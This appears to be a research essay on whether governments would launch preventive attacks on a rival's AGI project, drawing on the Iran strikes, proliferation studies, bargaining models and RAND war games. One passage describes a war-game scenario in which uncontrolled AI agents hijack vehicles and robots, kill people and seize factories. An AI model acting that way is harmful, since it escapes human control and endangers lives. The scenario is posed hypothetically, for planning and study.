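Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the roughly 90% needed for weapons. This was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had been visiting the plants, had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme.

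CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* adds that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had probably not decided to build a weapon. American officials worried that talks had stalled and that their chance to stop him was disappearing. Trump went much further than his analysts, later saying in an interview that Iran would have used a bomb on Israel "within the first week" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *From Bombing Iran to Negotiating Trump Explains His Red Line*).

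The destruction of Israel would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't end the United States, and Iran had no missile that could reach America. Trump joined Israel's campaign against Iran anyway, and the fact that he expected to lose little helps to explain why. According to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*, Israel's early success let him associate himself with a winning campaign at little risk to American lives. After the American strikes, Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at a US base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within days.

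Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated the programme. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that early intelligence assessments and the head of the IAEA suggested the strikes had set it back by perhaps only months. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and this time the war continued. In October, seven months into the war, Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would have to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end it.

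Months of US-Israeli bombing have not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs. Later that month, the IAEA's head said Iran retained "many capabilities", while Iranian officials blocked inspections, according to Gardenswartz's *Nuclear watchdog chief warns Iran maintains 'many capabilities'* (2026). On 9 November, Iran again refused to send its uranium abroad, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). Four days later, International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) reported that the IAEA still couldn't verify an underground enrichment plant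 and that about 441 kg of uranium was in question. Trump, meanwhile, saw no need for a nuclear deal.

The break-even formula treats an attack as either preventing the loss or failing to. In Iran, the first campaign seems to have caused some delay, and the attackers returned eight months later for a much longer war. A leader who expects a strike only to delay a rival should count the cost of repeating it, which makes *C* much larger than the cost of the first raid.

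### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that attacks and serious plans were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The coefficient doesn't mean that past conflict made an attack 2.8 times as likely. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the original code on the original data and got the same figures, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

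They also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to hold states back. If that applied to AI, it would support MAIM, because a frightened government's threat to strike would be believable even if striking risked retaliation or condemnation. The North Korean crisis of 1994 fits the finding. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop" North Korea's nuclear programme, though they expected such a war to be very bloody. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis before they had to choose.

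But none of the targets in this data set had nuclear weapons, so it can't show how leaders respond to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Seriously considering an attack is also much easier than carrying one out. The data include Kennedy's planning for an attack on China, but his successor didn't attack, partly because he feared war with China. Fuhrmann says in a later survey that the expected military consequences helped to deter the United States from bombing both China and North Korea, though he acknowledges that such factors were often not statistically significant.

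An American strike on a Chinese AI project would meet all three conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified: the two countries fought each other in Korea, their foreign policies often clash, and China is highly autocratic. A Chinese strike on an American project, which is the threat MAIM mostly relies on, would meet only the first two. Every country in Fuhrmann's survey that was attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic.

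*Unfair fights*, a study of power shifts and new nuclear programmes, found that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker than its rival. This implies that states close to equal in power, as the United States and China increasingly are, should be less likely to fight. However, Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* found that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes became more common overall between 1942 and 2023, even before the campaigns against Iran. Leaders today may therefore be more willing to strike than the Cold War record suggests.

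### Leaders' earlier beliefs

Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, used archives to compare how American presidents and Israeli prime ministers responded to nuclear programmes in China, North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. She argues that leaders' personal beliefs explain their choices better than political institutions or the balance of power. Kennedy and Johnson are a useful comparison because they faced the same Chinese programme with many of the same advisers.

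Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, explains the theory as Whitlark first set it out in a 2017 article. Leaders take office with views about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more or less likely. They also judge whether a particular rival could be deterred once it had the bomb. A leader who isn't worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and thinks the rival could be deterred won't even ask for military plans. Kennedy asked for plans because he had worried for years about nuclear weapons spreading and doubted that anyone could deter Mao. Johnson had thought less about their spread and had more faith in deterrence.

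Volpe admires the archival work but doubts that Johnson was an optimist about nuclear weapons. Johnson later championed the treaty against their spread, which is odd for an optimist. He also didn't need to order military plans, because Kennedy had already ordered them. Whitlark's article lists George H. W. Bush as a president who didn't consider force against North Korea, though his administration included well-known pessimists such as Dick Cheney. Few American officials have been optimistic about nuclear weapons, so optimism can't easily explain why attacks are rare.

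The theory is probably better at explaining which leaders ask for plans than which leaders carry them out. For AGI, it suggests looking at what politicians believed before a crisis. A president who had argued for years that no one could deter a state with superintelligence would be more likely to ask the Pentagon for options, whatever the intelligence agencies reported. Few politicians have a record that long on AGI, and Trump's record is hard to use because his views have changed.

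### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Even after Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon could do, leaders disagreed widely about how much a rival's bomb would harm them. They are likely to disagree even more about AGI, which nobody has seen used against a country. Kennedy could ask how many Chinese bombs would change the balance in Asia, but a president who asked a similar question about AGI today couldn't expect his advisers to agree even on what to count.

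Nuclear programmes also have measurable stages. Inspectors could report how much enriched uranium Iran had and how far it was enriched, though governments still disagreed about whether 60% was close enough to weapons grade to justify bombing. AI has no such scale, and the nearest equivalent might be a model that can do most AI research by itself, but even evaluators inside a company have struggled to say when a model reaches that point.

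Destroying AI facilities might delay a rival less than destroying a reactor would. Israel needed to hit only one building in each of its 1981 and 2007 strikes. Iran spread its programme over several sites, some of them underground, and the attackers still can't be sure what happened to its uranium. A large AI developer can spread its work across many data centres and keep copies of a model's weights on ordinary storage drives. An attack could still destroy chips that would take years to replace, which might matter a great deal in a close race.

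In March 2026, days after the new American and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones reportedly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, disrupting banks and other businesses that relied on them. But Iran was already at war and hitting many targets in the Gulf, and it showed no sign of trying to stop anyone from building AGI. The attacks show that a government under bombardment will target commercial data centres, though they are weak evidence of whether a government at peace would start a war by bombing one.

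The biggest difference between most of these cases and a clash over AI between the United States and China is that Iraq, Syria and Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. The closest parallel is the Soviet threat to China in 1969, when the two countries were fighting on their border and China had a small nuclear arsenal. Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders were worried enough to leave Beijing that October, and they agreed to border talks. But the Soviet Union never attacked, and China kept building bombs. So a threat can frighten a nuclear-armed rival into talks without stopping its weapons programme.

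The record of restraint may still be too reassuring. Eisenhower and Johnson could live with a rival's bomb because they could deter its use by threatening nuclear retaliation. A leader who believed that superintelligence would let a rival disarm his country could not rely on that threat for much longer. He would have a reason to attack that neither president had, and his own nuclear threats would be most useful before the rival succeeded.

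## How does uncertainty about the stakes affect the will to strike?

The break-even calculation compares attacking now with never attacking, but a leader who isn't sure what a rival's AGI would do can also wait and learn more. Nobody can undo a war, but a leader who holds off today can often still attack next month, and by then it may be clear that the fear was mistaken. Economists call the benefit of delaying an irreversible act the option value of waiting.

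### A worked example

Suppose a leader sees a 40% chance (*p*) that a rival's project will cause a feared loss of 100 (*L*). An attack would itself cause a loss of 20 (*C*). It would have a 60% chance of success today (*s*), but only a 50% chance (*s′*) if the leader waits for a reliable sign that the threat is real, because the rival will have had time to prepare.

A leader who never attacks expects to lose 0.4 × 100 = 40. A leader who attacks now loses 20 for certain and expects to lose another 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16 from cases where the threat is real and the attack fails, for a total of 36. A leader who waits loses nothing in the 60% of cases where the threat proves false. In the other 40%, the leader attacks, loses 20, and has an even chance of losing the 100, for an expected loss of 70. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.4 × 70 = 28.

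Waiting is better than attacking now, which is better than doing nothing. A leader who considered only attacking now or doing nothing would start a war that had a 60% chance of being unnecessary.

As long as a late attack would still be worthwhile (*s′L* is greater than *C*), waiting is better than attacking now if

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *L* × (*s* − *s′*)

The left side is the gain from waiting, which avoids an attack on a harmless project. The right side is the loss from waiting, which makes an attack on a dangerous project less likely to work. In the example, the gain is 12 and the loss is 4.

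The option of waiting also raises the certainty a leader needs before attacking. If this leader has no chance to learn more, they should attack if *p* is above 33%. If a reliable signal is coming, attacking now is best only if *p* is above 67%.

### When waiting is the worse choice

Waiting works badly if the chance of a successful attack is falling fast. The rival might bury its data centres, copy its models to secret sites, or build AI good enough to stop an attack. In the example, the leader does better by attacking now if a late attack would work less than 30% of the time.

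The signal might also come too late or not at all. Let *q* be the chance that, if the threat is real, the leader finds out in time, and assume that the leader never attacks without a signal. The expected loss from waiting is then 40 − 12*q*. If *q* is below one third, this is more than the 36 the leader would lose by attacking now.

The two problems make each other worse. The less likely a late attack is to succeed, the better the leader's intelligence has to be.

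| Chance that a late attack works | Waiting is better if the chance of a timely signal is above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 35% | 67% |
| Below 30% | waiting is always worse |

False alarms also affect the choice between attacking now and waiting. Suppose a late attack works half the time, and the leader's spies miss half of all real threats and wrongly flag a third of harmless projects. The expected loss from waiting is then 38, so attacking now looks slightly better.

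However, poor intelligence doesn't make every leader more aggressive. If no signal will ever come, a leader who puts *p* at 40% should attack now. One who puts it at 30% should do nothing, because the expected loss is 32 from attacking and 30 from accepting the risk. With a reliable signal on the way, both would have waited. Without one, leaders must act on what they already believe, so two presidents with slightly different hunches could make opposite decisions.

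### Why the two sides might fail to strike a deal

Waiting gives the two governments time to bargain. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should almost always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason rational leaders sometimes fail to make such a deal, according to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

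Suppose two states are in a dispute worth 100 to each of them over many years, 10 of it in the first year. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and would lose 10 from the fighting itself, so war is worth 40 to it. Next year its chance of winning falls to 10%, so war would be worth nothing to it and the rising state could demand everything. The most the rising state can offer today is all of the first year's benefits, worth 10, so the declining state does better by fighting. A permanent even split would give each side 50, but the rising state would have a strong incentive to break that agreement a year later.

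A declining state can have reason to strike even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In Fearon's account, it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Control of so much oil would have given Saddam Hussein a great deal of leverage, though nobody thought Iraq would go on from Kuwait to invade the United States. Chinese leaders could likewise fear that an American AGI would force them to give way in one dispute after another, even if they were sure the United States would never attack China.

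The speed of the change matters as much as its size. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, including preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over territory that would make its owner stronger. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 50% to 45% in a year, it could take the first year's 10 and keep a bargaining position worth about 31.5 in today's terms. The total of about 41.5 is slightly better than the 40 it could get by fighting, so a slow decline leaves room for a deal. An AGI that took twenty years to change the balance of power would be much less dangerous in this respect than one that took a year.

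Powell also shows why learning more doesn't always prevent war. In 1938 British officials weren't sure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, the officials grew more confident that no concession they could accept would be enough. Britain went to war knowing more about Hitler's aims than it had a year earlier. In the worked example, too, the leader who waits ends up attacking 40% of the time.

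Powell also argues that a state that has to keep paying for the forces that deter its rival may prefer to fight if removing the threat would be cheaper in the long run. Eisenhower reasoned similarly in a 1953 letter about an arms race that might never end. A long and expensive AI race could tempt leaders in the same way, though a war between nuclear powers would have to be very limited to be the cheaper choice.

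### When nobody knows the date

In Fearon's model, both states know when power will shift and by how much. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) instead treat the timing of a rival's new weapon as random. They find that a state with the weapon will fight to keep its monopoly only if the shift would be large compared with the losses from war and is likely to come soon.

Suppose the state with the weapon would win a war 90% of the time today but only 50% of the time once its rival has the weapon too. Suppose also that war costs each side a tenth of what is at stake, and that each year counts for 10% less than the year before. By their formula, a preventive war is then worthwhile if the rival has more than about an 11% chance of getting the weapon each year. If the rival's success would only reduce the first state's chance of winning to 65%, the threshold rises to about 44%. If the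 drop is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war, a preventive war is not worthwhile however likely the rival is to get the weapon.

A rival usually gets closer to success over time, so a state that is willing to fight has a reason to wait until the rival is almost there, and it may miss its chance by waiting. Bas and Coe think this could help explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American leaders expected the Soviet bomb in about 1953, so they had no need to prepare for war in 1948. When they rearmed after the Soviet test of 1949, it took only two years. But Bas and Coe acknowledge that the record is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that American leaders thought the losses and expense of a war would be too great.

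The model also explains why a rival would hide its progress. If the watching state could see everything, it could wait until the weapon was a few weeks away and then attack, certain of the danger. If it sees nothing, it can never be sure that the rival will succeed next month, so it is less inclined to attack. The Soviet Union benefited from such secrecy and delayed its first test until it had enough material for more bombs.

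*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) presents a later model in which a state sees its rival's progress imperfectly. The state again waits to strike until the rival's success seems imminent. The rival may acquire nuclear weapons unexpectedly, suspected progress may cause a crisis, or the state may start a preventive war that turns out to have been mistaken.

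AGI differs from these cases because no state has it yet, and nobody has seen what it would do in a war. Bas and Coe argue that such ignorance makes war less likely. Few inventions transform the balance of power, so a leader who knows little about the next one should expect a modest effect. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, another study of shifting power, concludes that when states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict.

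This reassurance is weaker for AGI than for an invention nobody had heard of. Company leaders have spent years telling governments that AGI will decide who leads the world, and a leader who believes them will expect it to matter more than the average invention. Bas and Coe find that war can break out even before either side has a new weapon, if both know what is coming and expect it to matter. They illustrate this with the Six-Day War of 1967. Some historians think Israel started that war partly because it feared an attack on its nuclear reactor, though others dispute this.

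### How uncertainty can cause a war

Uncertainty can also make a leader more willing to attack. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments. If everyone can see such an investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

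Neither side has a safe policy when one suspects the other of building AGI but cannot prove it. If the suspicious state never attacked without proof, its rival could build in secret, but if it attacked on every suspicion, the rival would gain nothing by holding back. Some attacks are therefore likely to hit states that had no AGI programme, much as the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

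AI falls between the visible and hidden cases because a large data centre is easy to find but its purpose isn't. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, openness about that purpose would help deterrence, because a state that knows it will be caught has less reason to start a project. In Bas and Coe's models, openness would help an attacker choose the best moment to strike. Their 2012 model assumes that the rival keeps trying to get the weapon whatever happens, whereas Debs and Monteiro's allows it to decide not to. Openness would therefore favour peace if Chinese threats could persuade Washington to stop a project, but would mainly help Beijing time an attack if American companies would carry on regardless.

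*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, includes another argument that uncertainty is dangerous. Sarah Kreps expects the most dangerous period to come before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that states tend to assume the worst when they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Similar doubts contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962.

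A leader who assumes the worst has much less reason to wait. Suppose analysts can say only that *p* is between 10% and 60%, and the other numbers are those in the worked example. A leader who uses the middle of the range, 35%, should wait if the chance of a timely signal is above about 10%. One who plans for 60% should wait only if that chance is above 89%. On the same evidence, only the second leader is likely to attack.

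Worst-case reasoning can also prevent a war if a leader applies it to the attack as well as to the threat. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could, at worst, start a nuclear war, and a leader who gives that enough weight won't attack, however likely the loss they fear from the rival's project. Leaders are most dangerous when they assume the worst about that project but expect their own air strikes to go well.

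Kreps recommends moving to AGI quickly and visibly to shorten the period of doubt. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. In the option-value calculation, speed also leaves less time for a signal to arrive before the window closes. Kreps assumes that governments will be able to follow each other's progress through benchmarks and the scale of training. That assumption is hard to reconcile with companies' growing use of models that outsiders never see.

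### Fearon's case against panic

In an essay for the Kreps and colleagues volume, Fearon argues that AGI probably wouldn't cause the kind of shift that his earlier theory requires. Nuclear weapons let even a weak state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon thinks even a superintelligent AGI is very unlikely to end that vulnerability.

He describes how rivals might counter each new threat from AGI. If AGI made the oceans transparent, states could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where submarine hunters couldn't reach them. If it produced a perfect missile shield, a rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the country, perhaps along drug traffickers' routes. A state with AGI would have to block all of these routes.

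Fearon argues that a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match. A stronger wrestler can win without caring much about the result. In an auction over vital interests, the weaker side can keep bidding by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its strength. An American AGI might help the United States win disputes over things China could live without, but Fearon doubts that it could force China to give up anything vital.

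Fearon also objects to arguments that assume a superintelligence could do anything physics allows. On that assumption, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Fearon thinks it more useful to ask what a superintelligence couldn't do. For instance, it couldn't predict which route an army would take if the general chose by tossing a coin in private. These limits matter to the decision to strike because a leader who treats every imaginable danger as a real possibility will always find a reason to attack.

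Some of the countermeasures, such as hiding nuclear bombs in a rival's cities, would themselves be frightening, and Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers. They would also take time, which a state might not have if it lost its ability to retaliate within months. But a leader doesn't need to be certain that Fearon is right to decide against an open attack. If the feared loss can happen only if Fearon is wrong, and the leader thinks he has an 80% chance of being right, *p* is at most 20%, which is too low to justify an open attack in any row of the first table.

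### Too early until it is too late

Suppose a leader thinks AGI could be decisive and plans to attack once the danger is clear. The evidence of danger will probably grow as the rival's project advances, but the chance of stopping the project will probably fall. The table shows one such leader's situation as a rival progresses, using invented numbers and a feared loss of 100.

| Stage of the rival's project | *p* | Chance an open attack works | Expected loss an open attack averts |
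|---|---|---|---|
| Better chatbots | 25% | 60% | 15 |
| AI does some AI research | 30% | 60% | 18 |
| AI does most AI research | 45% | 40% | 18 |
| Signs of superintelligence | 80% | 20% | 16 |

The leader would lose 20 by attacking openly, so an open attack isn't worthwhile at any stage. The leader goes from fairly relaxed to terrified, but isn't frightened enough in the first two stages, and an attack is less likely to work in the last two. If that loss were slightly smaller, attacking would be worthwhile in the middle two stages, but the leader would have to recognise the moment.

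Leaders would find it difficult to judge the stakes of a rival's AGI project. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold to AGI as "unknown, potentially unknowable". In a RAND exercise described in its report *Infinite Potential*, participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave its owner a lasting first-mover advantage. A leader would need that judgment before deciding to attack, and reaching it may take longer than the time in which an attack could still work.

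Automated AI research could make the window for a strike close suddenly. If progress speeds up several times over, evidence that would have taken two years to appear might arrive within a few months. Intelligence reports would still take weeks to reach a head of state, and armed forces would still need time to prepare. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent an attack. If so, the threat of a strike gives a government a reason to hurry, although MAIM is meant to make it stop.

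A leader who foresees all this might decide to attack early, before the evidence is in. The table shows that at the first stage there is a 75% chance that the project is harmless, and an attack would be expected to do more harm than it prevented. It would also be hard to explain to allies, voters or other members of the Politburo why the country had gone to war over a project that had so far produced only a better chatbot.

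### Cheaper acts

Espionage and sabotage don't need to be timed so precisely. The covert sabotage in the first table of break-even probabilities cost 2 and worked 10% of the time. For the leader above, it would avert an expected loss of 2.5 at the first stage and 8 at the last, so it is worthwhile at every stage. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack would probably be less destructive than a war but might have to be repeated. A government that can deny responsibility may be willing to repeat it.

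Spying can also make waiting safer. In the worked example, a leader with a 25% chance of a timely signal expects to lose 37 by waiting, and should attack now. If better spies raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss falls to 34 and the leader should wait. Good espionage against a rival's AI laboratories might therefore prevent a war, though the rival is unlikely to see it that way.

Karl Mueller of RAND makes a related case in the Kreps and colleagues volume. China's leaders might be content for the United States to reach AGI first, because they expect to copy the technology and put it to better use. Bombing the American laboratories would then destroy the technology they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

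If Beijing did want to slow the United States down, Mueller thinks small or deniable attacks would be harder to deter than large ones. A missile strike on American soil would be obvious and would likely draw a terrible response, while a faulty software update or a bribed engineer might never be traced to China. Some of these methods are so cheap that even a tiny chance of success makes them worth trying, but the easiest to hide may also do the least damage.

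Small attacks could still lead to a large war. A sabotaged company would probably improve its security and spread out its data centres, which would make a later open attack less likely to work. In the worked example, if sabotage lowered *s′* from 50% to below 30%, a leader who had been willing to wait should attack now. The victim might also retaliate, or blame sabotage for an accident.

Because so much depends on what leaders believe, Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. He admits that the American government would struggle to follow this advice, because its voice is small compared with those of companies trying to excite investors.

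### Keeping options open

Mueller and David Frelinger later built a strategy around uncertainty and called it "AGI Rideout". Under it, the United States would try to avoid disaster whatever course the technology took, and to keep as many long-term choices as possible for its leaders. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

The strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A president whose missiles could survive a Soviet first strike could wait to find out whether a radar warning was real before launching them. Resilience would give a president facing a Chinese AGI similar time to think.

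In the option-value calculation, countermeasures lower *L*, the feared loss, so they can give the president much less reason to attack even if uncertainty about AGI is unchanged. If they reduce *L* from 100 to 60 in the worked example, the expected loss is 29.6 from attacking now and only 24 from doing nothing, so poor intelligence is no longer a reason to attack. Waiting for a reliable signal is still the best choice, with an expected loss of 20.

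In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also calls for resilience and risk management to be at the centre of national AI strategy. The paper compares AI competition to a pentathlon, in which an athlete who loses one event can still win others. This is reassuring only if the first country to reach AGI couldn't use it to end the competition, so it depends on the same dispute about whether AGI would give a decisive advantage. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures are partly meant to ensure that the competition would continue.

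Hardening AI facilities would also protect against a Chinese attack, but the safest time to do it is before a rival is frightened enough to consider attacking. Suppose Beijing has the beliefs in the worked example and learns that a three-year American building programme will cut an attack's chance of success from 60% to 20%. A late attack would be barely worth making, so waiting would be as bad for Beijing as doing nothing, and it should attack before the work is finished. Once the work is finished, an attack would avert an expected loss of only 8 while causing a loss of 20, so Beijing should leave the data centres alone.

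## What have war games, models and planning studies found?

No leader is known to have had to decide whether to strike a rival's AGI project, so researchers have studied hypothetical cases. Much of this work comes from RAND, whose staff have analysed when states might attack, run games in which officials respond to imagined AGI crises, and modelled the race to AGI mathematically.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

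Burdette and Demelash (2025) used three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to study whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

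Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes in his newsletter. Three correspond roughly to terms in the break-even calculation. The expected shift in the balance of power determines *p* and *L*, the effectiveness of an attack is *s*, and its cost is *C*. The fourth is how inevitable the leader thinks conflict with the rival is, where conflict could mean a war or the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

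A leader who expects a war anyway has less to lose by starting one. Suppose the leader expects an open attack to cause a loss of 20 but also to avert a 50% chance of an equally harmful war later. The attack then adds only 10 to the leader's expected losses. With *s* at 0.6 and *L* at 100, the break-even probability falls from 33% to 17%. Leaders who have concluded that the United States and China will eventually fight over Taiwan might therefore attack an AGI project on much weaker evidence than leaders who think peace will last.

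The framework also suggests why a state that has AGI might be more willing to attack than a state that fears a rival will get it. Before anyone has AGI, a leader has to act on a forecast, whereas a leader whose own country has it knows what it can do and roughly what a rival could do with it. AGI might also provide better cyberweapons for disabling the rival's project and better defences against retaliation. The table compares the two positions using invented numbers.

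| | State that fears a rival's monopoly | State that has a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the feared loss (*p*) | 40% | 70% |
| Size of the loss (*L*) | 100 | 50 |
| Chance an attack works (*s*) | 40% | 80% |
| Harm from attacking (*C*) | 20 | 10 |
| Expected loss an attack averts | 16 | 28 |

The state with the monopoly has half as much at stake, since it would lose an advantage rather than its independence. It still attacks, because it is more certain of the danger and attacking would do it less harm.

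The nuclear record fits this pattern fairly well. In every case in the earlier table of decisions about rival weapons programmes, the state considering an attack already had nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed that it does). Iran and Iraq bombed each other's nuclear sites without having nuclear weapons, but they were already at war. Iran attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without going to war, so a monopoly alone is not enough to make a state attack.

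The finding is awkward for MAIM, which relies mostly on threats from the side that is behind. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a Chinese threat to strike before the United States reaches AGI is less credible than an American threat to stop China from following. But their comparison is only relative. It would hold if the chance of a Chinese attack were 1% and the chance of an American one were 3%, and then neither threat would be very credible.

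China might also become more willing to strike early if it expected the United States to use force to protect an AGI monopoly. Beijing might tolerate an American lead partly because it hopes to copy the technology and catch up. In the earlier example, the feared loss required four steps, each with a 70% chance, so its probability *p* was 24%. One of those steps was the follower failing to catch up. If Beijing thinks Washington would sabotage any Chinese AGI project, it might put the chance of that step at 95%. That would raise *p* to about 33%, roughly the point at which an open attack breaks even.

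RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which summarizes another study of preventive action, also treats the period after AGI emerges as dangerous, because a state that has just gained technological dominance may face challenges to it. The study argues that doubts about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is.

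A leader who attacks also has to be optimistic about war. In a passage Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believe both that a rival's AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without causing a general war that would be just as bad. Many people who accept the first belief will reject the second, which is a good reason to think war is unlikely even among leaders who take AGI very seriously.

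### Two Moonshots

RAND also runs a series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", usually with 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In most of the published runs, they play the president's senior national security advisers, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They hear about a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend to the president. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss their recommendations again. Girven, whose team runs the exercises, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. The stated aim is to prepare for crises rather than predict them.

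The scenario closest to a decision about a rival's project is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company has passed a threshold it claims represents AGI and wants government support.

Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American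 lead for an understanding with Beijing.

This supports the idea that beliefs about AGI affect what advisers recommend. But "aggressive" covers many kinds of action, and participants often proposed investing more, relaxing energy rules and giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. RAND's key takeaways don't mention bombing a Chinese data centre.

It is also unclear whether participants' beliefs shaped their recommendations or the reverse. Someone who arrives wanting to be tough on China may find it easy to believe in a large first-mover advantage because that belief supports the policy. RAND could test this by randomly assigning groups to a briefing that AGI would be decisive or a briefing that it would spread slowly. If the groups told it would be decisive were much more aggressive, the briefing would probably be the cause.

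### Who attacked Los Angeles?

In "Robot Insurgency", another scenario in the series, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupts water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government can't tell who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controls, and that these agents are spreading around the world and seizing factories.

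RAND reports that the participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they said, the attack would be an act of war, and the United States would have to respond assertively and try to head off Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought the government would struggle to mobilise against China while working closely with it.

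Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also pushed participants towards more aggressive responses. A government that expected sabotage and mistook an accident for an attack could therefore respond more harshly because it feared another. But participants were reacting to deaths and nationwide disruption, and they might have been much calmer about a cyberattack that quietly ruined a training run.

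### Players and presidents

The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 participants. Seven were current or former senior officials of the kind who might attend such a meeting, and ten were other current or former government staff. The remaining 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, 15 of them junior. In one run, 11 of the 12 participants were analysts. RAND had good reasons to seek a wide range of views, but the results are better evidence of how Washington's policy experts think than of how a president does.

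RAND also looked for people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, and they are probably more willing than most politicians to take AGI seriously. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, participants learn as a fact that uncontrolled AI agents exist. A real president would first have to be convinced of this, and might well ask whether the company that reported it was trying to raise money. Two Moonshots is more realistic in this respect, because participants have to judge claims from American intelligence and from a company that wants help.

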